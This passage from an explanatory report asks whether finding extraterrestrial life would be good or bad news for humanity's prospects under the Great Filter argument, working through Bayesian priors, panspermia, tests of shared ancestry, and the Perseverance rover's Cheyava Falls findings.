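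Computer models give some support to the last of these worries. In *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023), simulated species changed the temperature of their planet as they evolved. Conditions sometimes jumped from one stable state to another, but on average life maintained or improved them. If real planets behave like this, regulation may be too common to act as a severe filter. The proposal still has supporters, and *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias* (Cowing, 2025) summarises a recent restatement of it.

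Early extinction could also explain the silence by itself only if life almost never escaped it. Chopra and Lineweaver mention an earlier estimate of about 500,000 self-regulating planets in the Milky Way. If 10¹¹ galaxies each had that many, life would have survived its early period on 5 × 10¹⁶ planets, and later steps would have to stop life on practically all of them.

### Signals from the living

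Many people would see a message from another civilization as hopeful. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in 1978 that a single message would show that "it is possible to live through technological adolescence" (quoted in Reality Sandwich's *Techno-Adolescence and Type I Civilizations*).

In *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman develop a similar idea for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology such as artificial gases in a planet's atmosphere. They use a scheme that sorts planets into five classes:

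- Class I planets have no atmosphere, like Mercury.
- Class II planets have an atmosphere but no life, as Mars appears to.
- Class III planets have a little life, which hardly affects the planet.
- Class IV planets have abundant life, which changes the planet a great deal.
- Class V planets also have technology that uses energy on a global scale.

Earth is between Class IV and Class V, and will complete the transition only if it can balance its energy use with a renewable supply. If Class V planets were common, Haqq-Misra and colleagues would consider this good news, because many civilizations would have survived a stage like ours. They conclude that the filter would then be in our past or not exist. If life were common but technology absent, they would place the filter close to us, in the recent past or the near future.

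Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, takes the opposite view. His post on the blog Overcoming Bias was a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, who had written in Vox that UFOs were very unlikely to be alien probes, but would be a hopeful sign if they were, since at least one civilization would have got well beyond our level. Hanson replied that the empty sky fixes the size of the whole filter. If some civilization has passed us without becoming huge and visible, then less of the filter lies below its level and more lies above it, so we have more of the filter still to face. He added that any aliens visiting Earth would probably be here to stop us from expanding.

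Haqq-Misra and colleagues disagree with Hanson because they ask whether a civilization like ours can survive, while he asks whether it can expand. We can separate these questions by splitting q into the chance that a civilization survives its dangerous early period and the chance that a surviving civilization then expands. The figures below are invented, and the first three rows in each column multiply to 10⁻²².

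| Chance of | Before any find | After finding that Class V planets are common |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching our stage (rs) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 |
| Surviving from our stage | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 |
| Expanding, for a survivor | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Surviving and expanding (q) | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²¹ |

In this example, our chance of survival rises from one in a million to one in ten, while our chance of expanding becomes a billion times smaller. Each side is right about the quantity it cares about. Hanson is also right that the Great Filter would still lie ahead of us, since it covers every step up to an expanding civilization, but it would not have to kill anybody. He noted in 1998 that if travel between the stars is practically impossible, humanity has a good chance of surviving and little prospect of going far. Haqq-Misra and colleagues likewise allow that a galaxy of technological planets might mean each civilization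 is confined to its own planetary system.

A single message would be much weaker evidence of survival than a galaxy full of Class V planets, because we are more likely to detect civilizations that broadcast for a long time. Suppose one in a thousand broadcasts for a million years and the rest for only a thousand years each. At any given moment, about half of the civilizations broadcasting would be long-lived, even though 99.9% of all civilizations die young. Sagan's message would therefore show that survival is possible, but not how likely it is. For that, we would need to know what fraction of civilizations last, and counting the technological planets among all the inhabited ones would get us closer to that number.

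A signal would also be worse news for expansion the nearer its source, as Hanson wrote in 1998. If there has been about one civilization like ours per galaxy, then about 10¹¹ have had the chance to expand, and q can be no more than about 10⁻¹¹. A signal from within 1,000 light years would suggest a few thousand such civilizations in the Milky Way alone, because so little of its disc lies that close to us. If other galaxies are similar, the total would be over 10¹⁴, and q would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴.

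Hanson would welcome only the discovery of an expanding civilization, perhaps one whose works we had mistaken for natural objects. Even this would be limited comfort, because if it were the only one among 10²² planets, it would rule out values of rsq far below 10⁻²², but q could still be the small factor. It could also be dangerous to meet, since Hanson expects an expanding civilization to overpower any less advanced life in its way.

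In 1998 he wrote that a failure to detect radio signals would be good news, but in 2021 he wrote that looking farther into space and still finding it dead would be bad news. The two claims are compatible because they concern different searches. Finding no civilizations like ours would suggest that few have reached our stage, so more of the filter may be behind us. If we searched distant galaxies for expanding civilizations and found none, that would suggest the whole filter is larger than we thought, and some of the extra difficulty might lie ahead.

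## Does the argument survive a full Bayesian analysis?

The argument survives a full Bayesian analysis if we judge each step separately, but it can reverse if we think one step being easy suggests that the others are easy too. The examples so far divided the probability among a few possible locations for the filter. A full analysis treats r, s and q as unknown numbers between 0 and 1. Verendel and Häggström did this analysis to test Hanson's and Bostrom's reasoning.

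### The model

The model assumes that N is known and very large. It treats the silence as a failure on every planet, which has probability (1 − rsq)^N, as before. Finding simple life on another planet counts as a success in a single trial with probability r, and finding a civilization like ours counts as a success in a single trial with probability rs.

Updating works as it did for the neighbours' post, except that there is now a separate hypothesis for every combination of r, s and q. We multiply the prior weight of each combination by the probability it gives to the evidence, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. After the silence and a find of microbes:

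posterior weight ∝ prior weight × (1 − rsq)^N × r

The middle factor removes combinations that would have produced a sky full of visible civilizations. The last factor favours combinations in which life starts easily, so it gives r = 0.5 five times as much weight as r = 0.1, and gives r = 10⁻¹⁰ almost none.

Verendel and Häggström measure humanity's prospects by the expected value of q, which is its average over the posterior. An expected q of 0.02 means a 2% chance that a civilization like ours expands, but q itself need not be near 0.02. The same average could come from a 2% probability that expansion is almost certain and a 98% probability that it is almost impossible.

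The paper leaves out one obvious success, life on Earth, because of the observation selection effect that Bostrom described. It acknowledges that whether to exclude Earth is unsettled and depends on a disputed choice between rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

They tried three priors and presented the results as graphs. The approximate figures in the table and the other values of q in this section are this report's own calculations for N = 10²².

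| Prior | Expected q after the silence | After microbes as well | After a civilization like ours instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 0.038 | 0.020 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Log-uniform down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, independent | 0.0042 | 0.0035 | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| Log-uniform, with r = s = q | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first two priors support Hanson and Bostrom, and the third contradicts them.

### A uniform prior

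Under the uniform prior, all values of r, s and q between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the expected value of q starts at 0.5. Accounting for the fact that we have detected no other civilizations lowers it to 0.038, and discovering extraterrestrial microbes would roughly halve that.

The halving is easier to see in orders of magnitude. A chance of 10⁻⁵ accounts for five orders, and r, s and q must together account for at least 22 to explain the silence. The uniform prior gives very little weight to small chances, so the total is almost certainly close to the minimum of 22. Every way of dividing those 22 orders among the three steps is about equally likely.

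Dividing the 22 orders of magnitude among q, r and s is like breaking a stick 22 units long at two random points and giving each of them a piece. On average q gets a third of the stick, or about 7 orders of magnitude. Finding microbes would show that r's piece is very short, so q and s would share nearly the whole stick, and q would get 11 orders of magnitude on average. The chance that q's piece is less than one unit long, which would make q greater than 0.1, would fall from about 9% to 4.5%. Finding a civilization like ours would show that r and s both have short pieces, leaving practically the whole stick for q.

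Verendel and Häggström doubt that the uniform prior is reasonable. Life might need a particular long RNA molecule to assemble by chance, which could easily make r less than 10⁻⁵⁰. The uniform prior gives that possibility a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰, which all but rules it out. The prior also fits the existing evidence badly, because it gives the silence we observe in the sky a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹.

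### A log-uniform prior, step by step

The second prior is log-uniform, meaning that r is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. The physicist Max Tegmark had suggested such a prior in a similar setting. It needs a lower limit, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude below 1, and Verendel and Häggström chose 10⁻¹⁰⁰, "somewhat arbitrarily". So r has a 1% chance of lying between 0.1 and 1, and the same chance of lying between 10⁻⁴¹ and 10⁻⁴⁰.

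We can calculate by hand the effect of finding microbes if we assume that the silence rules out every combination with rsq of 10⁻²² or more, and no others.

1. Before any evidence, expected q is 1/(100 × ln 10), or 0.0043. Almost all of this comes from cases where q is fairly close to 1, since tiny values add practically nothing to an average. In those cases q accounts for about 0.4 of an order.
2. If q is that large, r and s must account for the other 21.6 orders. They could each account for anything from 0 to 100 orders, so we can picture them as a point in a square with sides of 100. They fall short only in a small triangle in one corner, which is 2.3% of the square. So 97.7% of the cases with a large q are compatible with the silence.
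3. Of all cases, whatever the size of q, 99.8% are compatible with the silence. Expected q after the silence is therefore 0.0043 × 0.977/0.998, which is 0.0042.
4. Now we find microbes. This makes r fairly close to 1, so it too accounts for only about 0.4 of an order. If q is also large, s must account for about 21.1 orders alone, and the chance of that is 79%.
5. Among all cases with r close to 1, s and q must account for 21.6 orders between them, and 97.7% of cases manage it. Expected q is now 0.0043 × 0.79/0.977, which is 0.0035.

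The discovery lowers expected q by about a sixth. That is much less than under the uniform prior, because under this prior s is probably small enough to explain the silence by itself, so it matters little that r can no longer explain it.

The prior is also very pessimistic. It gives humanity a 0.4% chance of expanding before we account for the silence of the sky, and the silence barely changes this. Someone who held this prior would have little reason to worry about the Great Filter in particular, because they would already consider success at any unfamiliar step improbable.

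### How low can the chances go?

The result depends heavily on the choice of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as the prior's lower limit. If the prior stops at 10⁻³⁰, finding microbes roughly halves expected q, from 0.011 to 0.0058. If it extends to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, expected q starts even lower and falls by only about 2%. The lower the prior extends, the more certain we are that s is tiny, and the less we need r.

*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) describes a further problem with the log-uniform prior. Physics suggests a lower limit, based on the number of configurations the observable universe could have, but it is so low that the prior chance of any aliens in the observable universe would be about 10⁻¹²². No evidence could persuade someone who started with this prior that aliens exist, because it would always be more likely that they had hallucinated the evidence.

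Lacki proposes a prior based on the number of conditions that intelligence requires. If there are ten conditions and each has a one in two chance of being met, the overall chance is about one in a thousand. With a hundred conditions, it is about 10⁻³⁰. We may not know even roughly how many conditions there are, so he spreads the probability evenly over the order of magnitude of that number. This "log log" prior allows for extremely small chances without being dominated by them. Using it, he calculates an 18% probability that there are aliens in the observable universe, while other assumptions give between 1.4% and 47%.

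Finding microbes would be worse news if we applied the log log prior to s instead of the log-uniform one. With a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the log log prior gives a 72% chance that s is greater than 10⁻²², which would make it too large to explain the silence on its own. The log-uniform prior gives a 22% chance of this.

The range we allow for s matters most once we know that life starts easily. Suppose r and q could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but we are sure that at least one microbial planet in a thousand produces a civilization. Expected q would be about 0.0035 before the find and less than 10⁻²⁰ after it, because only a very small q could then explain the silence.

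This affects the reassuring conclusion of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. Their estimates of the rate at which life starts spanned some 200 orders of magnitude, but their estimates of a civilization's lifespan spanned only about eight. When they updated on the silence, the median chance that a planet develops life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the method, while the median lifespan fell by at most a factor of 2. The silence mostly lowers whichever factor we were least sure of, so they concluded that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence gives little reason to expect extinction.

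They add that this could change if our uncertainty about the past factors came to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life of independent origin would remove most of the uncertainty about how easily life starts. In their main model, the chance that life leads to intelligence ranges over only three orders of magnitude, so the find could bring the total below seven. But they chose that narrow range for simplicity. In his guide to the paper, Sandberg writes that the true uncertainty about this step may also be around a hundred orders of magnitude. If he is right, the steps from life to intelligence could still be the main reason we see no aliens, even after a find of microbes. If the narrow range is closer to the truth, the discovery would take away the reassurance.

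### What if the steps are linked?

The first two priors treat r, s and q as independent, so learning one of them doesn't directly change our estimates of the others. Verendel and Häggström suggest that this may be wrong, because some universes may be generally good at producing complexity and others generally sterile. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, seem to divide in this way. If universes do too, r, s and q should tend to be large together or small together.

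Their third prior takes this to an extreme by making all three equal. The silence then requires the cube of their common value to be less than 10⁻²², so the value must be less than about 4.6 × 10⁻⁸. It could be far lower, and its average is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Microbes would be much easier to find if the value were near the top of this range than if it were 10⁻⁵⁰. Finding them therefore raises the estimate and, because q equals r, raises our prospects too.

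The discovery raises our chance of expanding a hundredfold, but only from one in 5 billion to one in 50 million. Under this prior, our chance could never exceed 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 22 million. Under the independent log-uniform prior, the same discovery is bad news, but it still leaves us with a chance more than 100,000 times as high.

In an appendix, Verendel and Häggström answer the obvious criticism that r, s and q are surely not exactly equal by showing that they don't have to be. They give a small probability ε to the uniform prior and the remaining 1 − ε to the equal-values prior, so that no region of possible values is ruled out in advance. As ε shrinks towards zero, expected q approaches its value under the equal-values prior, both before and after the find. The find raises expected q under that prior, so it also raises it under the mixture if ε is small enough.

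With 10²² planets, ε need not be small. The silence has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ under the uniform prior, so observing it shifts nearly all the weight to the equal-values prior, almost regardless of how little weight that prior started with.

Mixing the equal-values prior with the independent log-uniform one is a harder test, since both can easily explain the silence. If each gets half the weight, expected q is 0.0022 after the silence and 0.0035 after microbes are found. The find is still good news as long as the equal-values prior has at least 19% of the weight.

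But here the reason is different. Given the silence, finding microbes on the first planet we checked would be extremely unlikely if the steps had equal values. The find is about 20 million times as likely if the steps are independent, so it all but rules out equal values, the hypothesis that made our prospects look worst. Expected q rises because we have dropped that hypothesis, not because an easy origin of life has shown that expansion is easy.

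### When would a link make the news better?

A simpler model shows that whether a link makes microbes good news depends on which steps it connects. Kipping and Lewis (2024) retell a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* A jar holds an unknown compound, and a row of beakers holds water. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly every beaker or in almost none. It would dissolve in half of them only if the small differences between the beakers were just enough to change the result.

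Kipping and Lewis think that life should likewise arise on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any, and that the same may hold for multicellular life and technology. They express this with the Haldane prior, in which the probability density of each fraction F is proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)). This prior concentrates its weight near both 0 and 1, while the log-uniform prior concentrates it only near 0, which is why the log-uniform prior makes our prospects so poor from the start.

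In a rough version of their idea, each step is either easy, so that it nearly always succeeds, or hard enough to explain the silence on its own. Unlike in the three-place example, more than one step can be hard. Suppose there are 2,000 universes, and each step is easy in half of them, independently of the others. All three steps are easy in 250 universes, which the silence rules out. Of the 1,750 left, the future step is easy in 750, or 43%. Finding microbes leaves only the 750 universes where the origin of life is easy, and the future step is also easy in 250 of those, or 33%. The find is bad news, as Hanson and Bostrom said, because it lowers the chance that the future step is easy.

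Now suppose that half of the 2,000 universes are friendly, with a 90% chance that each step is easy, and half are hostile, with a 10% chance. All the steps are easy in 729 of the friendly universes and in one hostile one. Ruling those out leaves 1,270, and the future step is easy in 270 of them, or 21%. The origin of life is also easy in 270, and in 90 of those the future step is easy too. Finding microbes therefore raises the chance of an easy future step from 21% to 33%.

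The table adds two other cases, again with invented figures. In the third row, the middle steps are easy in 90% of the universes where life starts easily and in 10% of the others. In the last row, those percentages are reversed.

| How the steps are linked | Future step easy, given the silence | After finding microbes |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 43% | 33% |
| All three steps tend to be easy or hard together | 21% | 33% |
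| An easy origin tends to go with easy middle steps | 35% | 9% |
| An easy origin tends to go with hard middle steps | 49% | 47% |

The first two rows end at the same figure. Someone who thinks the difficulty of all the steps is linked takes the silence as a sign that every step is hard, including those still ahead of us, so she starts out more worried than someone who sees no link. Finding microbes would relieve that extra worry.

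If only the two past steps are linked, finding microbes is much worse news than if no steps are linked. It would suggest that the middle steps are easy too, which removes both past explanations for the silence. A link can therefore make the news less bad only if it includes the future step. In this model, no link would help if we found a civilization like ours, because both past steps would be easy and only the future one could explain the silence.

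### Are the steps really linked?

A link between the origin of life and the future step is the hardest kind to justify, because starting life depends on chemistry, while spreading among the stars depends on engineering and on whether a society survives and wants to go. It isn't clear why a universe whose chemistry readily produces cells should also produce stable governments. Verendel and Häggström note that social science may be relevant if the filter concerns the growth of complex societies.

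A more concrete possibility is that the same dangers threaten life at every stage. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that the filter may lie "simply in the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe" rather than in any single step. A gamma-ray burst, for example, is an enormous explosion in space that could strike a species at any point in its development. If the danger is general, finding that life has survived elsewhere would suggest that the universe is less dangerous than we feared and that our own prospects are better. But microbes are a poor guide, since they could survive many disasters that would end a civilization.

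It is easier to see how the origin of life could affect the middle steps. Lacki gives the example of the genetic code, which determines how cells translate DNA into proteins. The code became nearly fixed very early in life's history, because changing it would scramble the proteins made from existing genes. If intelligence can evolve only with certain codes, the way life began may have largely determined whether intelligence would evolve.

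This could make microbes less worrying. In his guide to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg imagines two kinds of life. "A life", like ours, has a genetic system flexible enough to evolve intelligence, while the genetic system of "B life" is too rigid. Evolution can't select for future benefits, so it may usually produce B life first. If B life starts a billion times as often as A life, only about one inhabited planet in a billion could evolve intelligence. Microbes would be common and intelligence extremely rare, as in the last row of the table. After a discovery, we could partly test this by studying how the new organisms store and use genetic information. If their system were as flexible as ours, this explanation would be much less convincing.

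Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also reply directly to Verendel and Häggström. Their main analysis treats the factors as independent, but they acknowledge in a footnote to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that strong enough correlations would affect the argument. They tested two possible sources of correlation, gamma-ray bursts and panspermia (the transfer of living organisms between planets or star systems), and found only a modest effect. But both mainly connect the fates of neighbouring planets, while the third prior connects the difficulty of successive steps across the whole universe. A modest effect in those two cases therefore doesn't rule out a reversal.

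### Can Earth's history settle the prior?

Verendel and Häggström still think that Hanson's and Bostrom's intuition "has some appeal". They call their own third prior a bit too extreme to be a very good choice, but think it shows that the argument needs some condition on the prior. They also advise treating every result as highly tentative. Most fields have either solid independent evidence for the prior or enough data for its influence to fade, but this one has neither.

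The dates of the main steps in Earth's history don't supply the missing evidence because, as with the burglar's locks, very hard steps are evenly spaced on average, however much their difficulty differs.

In *Lecture 12* (2016), the probabilist David Aldous applies this to seven steps between a newly formed planet and a technological civilization. Life on Earth has a window of about five billion years, so seven very unlikely steps should divide it into eight intervals averaging a little over 600 million years each. Aldous finds the actual dates "quite consistent" with this, and so with the idea that civilizations like ours are extremely rare. But the dates would fit equally well whether each step had a chance of one in a thousand or one in 10²⁰, so we can't use them to choose between a prior that stops at 10⁻³⁰ and one that stops at 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

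Some critics object that evolution did not have to follow a single sequence of steps, since many other routes might have led to intelligence. Aldous (2012) argues mathematically in *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* that this objection "has no force" against the timing test. His result does not establish the combined probability of all the routes, which is what s measures. It also concerns paths through history rather than links between r, s and q, so it neither supports nor undermines the reversal under the third prior.

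Timing is more useful for estimating how many hard steps there were. The Overcoming Bias post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter* considers steps that life can keep attempting until it succeeds. The time between the last such step and the end of Earth's habitability should be about as long as the gaps between steps. The post takes an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for another 1.75 to 3.25 billion years and infers that there have been only one or two such steps, none in the last half billion years.

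That would make the filter "lumpy", with most of the difficulty in a few places. This is encouraging, according to the post, because those places may all be behind us, whereas a filter spread evenly over every step certainly has some difficulty still ahead. The equal-values prior spreads the filter as evenly as possible, which is why it gives humanity such poor odds even after the good news. But if Earth has only about 0.9 billion years of habitability left, the gaps would be shorter, leaving room for more hard steps and less reason to expect a lumpy filter.

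## What would life on Mars or an icy moon show, if life can travel between worlds?

Life on Mars or an icy moon would show that life starts easily only if it didn't share an ancestor with life on Earth. Planets exchange rocks, and microbes may be able to travel inside them, so Mars could have life even if life began only once in the observable universe. Finding related life there would therefore not reveal a second origin, and r could still be 10⁻²². Bostrom's selection effect applies to related life as much as to us, because we both descend from the same origin, wherever it took place.

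### How rocks carry life between planets

When a large enough asteroid hits Mars, it throws some of the surface into space. Rock has to leave at about 5 kilometres a second to escape the planet's gravity. The impact melts or vaporises whatever lies directly beneath it, but a little farther out, the shock can fling surface rock upward at that speed without crushing or heating it much. Some of the pieces circle the Sun until they hit another planet. Collectors have found several hundred Martian meteorites on Earth, and some contain trapped gas that matches the Martian atmosphere. *Feasibility of Detecting Interstellar Panspermia in Astrophysical Environments* (2021) calls the evidence for such exchanges between nearby planets strong.

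Rock can travel from Earth to Mars too, although Earth's stronger gravity and thicker air make it harder to launch. *Seeding Life on the Moons of the Outer Planets via Lithopanspermia* (Worth, Sigurdsson and House, 2013) simulated the paths of rocks thrown off both planets. (Lithopanspermia is the spread of life between worlds in rocks.) In the simulations, material moved frequently among the rocky inner planets. Many rocks also fell back onto their original planet within the first million years, so life could have returned to a planet after an impact had sterilised it.

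A microbe would have to survive the launch, the journey and the landing, and the journey may be the hardest part. The interior of the Martian meteorite reported in 1996 to contain possible signs of life seems never to have got hotter than about 40°C on its way here. But that rock spent about 16 million years in space, and the longest relevant experiments have lasted only a few years. Bacterial spores survived nearly six years on a satellite when shielded from ultraviolet light, and dried clumps of a hardy bacterium survived three years outside the International Space Station. Nobody knows how many would survive a million years inside a rock.

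A few rocks travel between worlds much faster than the rest, which improves the odds that microbes arrive alive. *Subsurface Exolife* (2017) cites calculations from 2000 that found the transfer of microbes from Mars to Earth highly probable, assuming Mars had microbes.

The icy moons are much harder to reach. Worth and colleagues found that rock from Earth and Mars could get to the moons of Jupiter and Saturn, but only rarely. They tracked only the rocks, and the landing would probably kill most microbes on board. Europa, which orbits Jupiter, and Enceladus, which orbits Saturn, have almost no air to slow a rock down, so it would typically hit at 20 kilometres a second or more. Any survivors would then have to get through kilometres of ice to the ocean below. Worth and colleagues think transfer was most likely during the heavy bombardment of the early Solar System and the billion or two years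 that followed, when the moons were warmer and probably had little or no ice.

### Relatives from next door and from other stars

Hanson wrote that if life began on Earth or Mars and then crossed to the other planet, "we don't know much more than we did before". He thought we would learn more if life had come from beyond the Solar System.

If life can travel between worlds, life on Earth could have begun around an older star and spent perhaps ten billion years getting through hard steps, many of them before the Earth existed. Hanson found this plausible because the earliest life we know of was already very complex. Life's early start on Earth would then show only how soon it arrived here, so Kipping's odds of up to 13 to 1 for a fast origin would no longer apply.

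The other reason is that the spread of life would give later steps more places to happen. Suppose life began only once among 10²² planets, but spread to all 10¹¹ planets in its galaxy. Its rare origin could have explained the whole filter if it had stayed on one planet, but now 10¹¹ planets have had a chance to produce an expanding civilization, so s and q together must account for a factor of 10¹¹. Some of that factor could be in our future.

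So panspermia between stars would help an optimist's case by allowing more hard steps in the past, but hurt it by making a rare origin explain less. Hanson thought complex cells were less likely than simple ones to make such journeys, because they tolerate extreme conditions less well. *Feasibility of Detecting Interstellar Panspermia in Astrophysical Environments* calls panspermia between stars debated and rather speculative. Finding life on Mars related to ours would do little to support it, because that life could have come from Earth.

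### Adding kinship to the example

In the example with three places, Mars had life 30% of the time if life starts easily, and never if it doesn't. We can now divide that 30% into 25% for independent life and 5% for life related to ours. If the origin of life is the filter, Mars still has a 5% chance of having related life. These figures are invented, like the others.

Imagine 100 universes that match the prior:

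| Where the filter lies | Independent life on Mars | Related life on Mars | No life on Mars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Middle steps | 10 | 2 | 28 | 40 |
| Future | 5 | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| All | 15 | 5 | 80 | 100 |

If we find life on Mars but can't tell where it came from, we could be in any of the 20 universes where Mars has life. The filter lies in the future in 6 of them, a share of 30%. If we then prove that the life began independently, 15 universes remain and the share rises to 33%, as in the original example. If we prove that it is related to us, 5 universes remain and the share returns to the original 20%. If Mars has no life, the filter lies in the future in 14 of 80 universes, or 17.5%.

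In this example, not knowing whether the life is related to ours makes the future share only three percentage points lower than if we knew it was independent, because independent life started out three times as likely as related life. If rocks carried life between worlds so easily that related life had a 25% chance instead of 5%, finding life of unknown origin would raise the future share only to 25%.

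Doubt about whether the life arose independently matters far more to someone who was almost sure that life is hard to start. Suppose she gives a 99% probability that the Great Filter lies at the origin of life, and divides the last 1% between the middle steps and the future in the usual ratio of two to one, which leaves about 0.3% for the future. Finding microbes of unknown origin on Mars would raise that only to about 2%, because she would conclude that they were probably related to life on Earth.

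She would find it much harder to explain microbes on Europa as relatives of life on Earth. If the chance of related life there were one in a thousand, and the chance of independent life were still 25% when life starts easily, the same kind of find would raise her future share to 24%. The person who began with 20% would end at 33%, almost the same as after a proven second origin.

Europa's ocean also differs from early Earth in ways that Mars doesn't, so an unusual environment shared with Earth, which Hanson allowed for, would be a less convincing explanation for life there. *Subsurface Exolife* makes the narrower point that life on Europa or Enceladus would help show how likely life is to start on worlds with hidden oceans.

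### How could we recognise a second origin?

All known life on Earth stores its genes in DNA, except for some viruses, which use the closely related molecule RNA. It builds its proteins from almost the same set of about twenty amino acids and translates genes into proteins using almost the same genetic code. If Martian organisms stored information in a molecule with a different backbone or different letters, they would probably have a separate origin.

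Another test for shared ancestry is the handedness of molecules. Most amino acids come in two mirror-image forms, and proteins on Earth use almost exclusively the left-handed one. The sugars in DNA are all right-handed. Life that used the opposite forms would be very unlikely to share our ancestry, since a cell couldn't easily switch all its molecules at once.

We would learn much less from finding the same handedness, because half of all independent life would match ours if each origin of life settles on one form by chance. In the example, a match would lower the number of universes with independent life from 15 to 7.5 and leave the 5 with related life. The future share would fall only from 30% to 28%. It would fall even less if chemistry favours one form, and some meteorites do contain a slight excess of left-handed amino acids.

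A different set of building blocks would also be good evidence of a separate origin. Chemists have found dozens of amino acids in meteorites that life on Earth doesn't use in its proteins, so life that began separately could have used different ones. But similar building blocks wouldn't necessarily mean a shared origin, because life that began separately could use the same molecules if they are the easiest to make or the most useful.

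Better evidence of kinship would come from details that could easily have been different. The genetic code is one, because many other ways of matching gene sequences to amino acids would probably work. If Martian microbes used our code, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Biologists could then compare the microbes' genes with those of organisms on Earth to estimate when the two lines separated. They would first have to rule out contamination, since a microbe that looks exactly like one from Earth may have travelled to Mars on the spacecraft.

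Life on two planets could share an origin but look unrelated if the lineages split early enough. Many biologists think that simpler life based on RNA came before DNA and proteins. If life at that stage crossed between the planets, its descendants could have developed different genetic codes and different sets of amino acids. We might then conclude that life had started twice, when only the later steps had happened twice.

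In Hanson's list, the first thing that reproduces is step 2 and the first simple cell is step 3. If both worlds inherited step 2 from a common source, finding cells on both would suggest that step 3 is easy but would leave step 2 as a possible filter. If we divide the 40% for the origin of life equally between those steps, crossing out only step 3 would raise the future share to 25%, compared with 33% if we crossed out both.

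### Why fossils may never settle it

Most of these tests need fairly intact molecules. The oldest DNA recovered on Earth is about two million years old, while the Martian rocks that interest scientists formed more than three billion years ago. Amino acids last longer, but after an organism dies they slowly convert between left- and right-handed forms until both are equally common. The cold on Mars would slow this down, but radiation breaks up organic molecules near the surface.

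The only surviving traces of life on Mars may be minerals and altered carbon. Microbes that get energy from iron or sulfur can leave minerals behind as waste, but those minerals would look much the same whatever genetic molecule the microbes had used. So we could be certain that Mars once had life and still not know whether it was related to life on Earth.

It is also hard to rule out that life of that age is related to life on Earth. Jezero, the crater that NASA's Perseverance rover has been exploring since 2021, formed about 3.9 billion years ago (Stahl, 2026, *Mars rover samples what could be one of the oldest rocks*). Worth and colleagues expect the most transfers around then and over the following billion or two years. If the genetic date for the last universal common ancestor is right, Earth already had life when Jezero formed.

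Proof that ancient Martian fossils were biological would therefore leave most people near the 30% in the example. The person who was 99% sure of a hard origin would barely change her mind, unless the fossils preserved chemistry that could rule out a shared ancestor.

### What Perseverance found at Cheyava Falls

The most discussed possible evidence of Martian life is in a rock called Cheyava Falls, which lies in a river channel that once fed Jezero crater. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes the rock as a mudstone containing organic carbon. It has dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, which the rover team calls "poppy seeds", and larger "leopard spots", up to a millimetre across, with dark rims and pale centres.

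The specks and rims contain iron and phosphorus, probably in the mineral vivianite. The pale centres contain iron and sulfur, probably in greigite. Both minerals appear to have formed after the mud settled, when iron and sulfur in it gained electrons, probably from the organic carbon. The rock where the rover detected the most organic matter also had the most of these minerals and the least red colour, which comes from oxidised iron. The rock was reddest at another site in the same formation, where the rover detected no organic matter.

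On Earth, microbes produce minerals like these in mud. They get energy by passing electrons from organic matter to iron. When the usable iron runs out, some microbes can use sulfate instead, which yields less energy. Hurowitz and colleagues suggest this could explain the pattern in the leopard spots, because the sulfur mineral is in the middle, where the iron may have run out first.

Their starting assumption, however, is that no life was involved, and they ask how ordinary chemistry could have made each mineral.

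Iron is fairly easy to explain without microbes, because many organic compounds can pass electrons to it at temperatures between 10 and 80°C. The compounds could have formed on Mars without life or arrived from space, but nobody yet knows whether the ones in this rock can drive the reaction.

The sulfur is harder to explain without life. Volcanic gases could have supplied it in the right form, but the rover had found no sign of a suitable source nearby. Organic matter can also convert sulfate to that form without microbes, but the reaction is extremely slow below about 150 to 200°C. The rock shows no clear evidence of heating, and it would have had to be buried more than about 5 kilometres deep to get that hot.

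This gap in the non-biological explanation doesn't prove that microbes made the spots. Similar spots occur in old rocks on Earth, and geologists still disagree about whether life made those. Hurowitz and colleagues call the features a "potential biosignature", which means they are consistent with life but researchers need more data to tell whether life made them.

Perseverance drilled a core, called Sapphire Canyon, from the rock, and laboratories on Earth could test it in ways that the rover can't. For example, they could measure its sulfur isotopes, because microbes that use sulfate tend to concentrate the lighter isotopes in the minerals they leave behind. As of November 2026, *Mars Sample Return* (Anderson, 2026) still described evidence of ancient life in the rover's samples as only a possibility.

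Another sample from Jezero supports the idea that the area was once habitable. *Fe-phosphates in Jezero Crater as evidence for an ancient habitable environment* (2025) concludes that the sample's iron phosphates formed in cool water with chemical sources of energy. That doesn't show that anything lived there, but if Mars once suited life, finding it sterile would be slightly more reassuring.

### How far should a doubtful find move us?

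NASA scientists proposed a scale in 2021 for reporting how strong a claim of this kind is. The Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale has seven steps:

1. Scientists detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the sign in that environment.
4. They show that no known non-biological source is plausible there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
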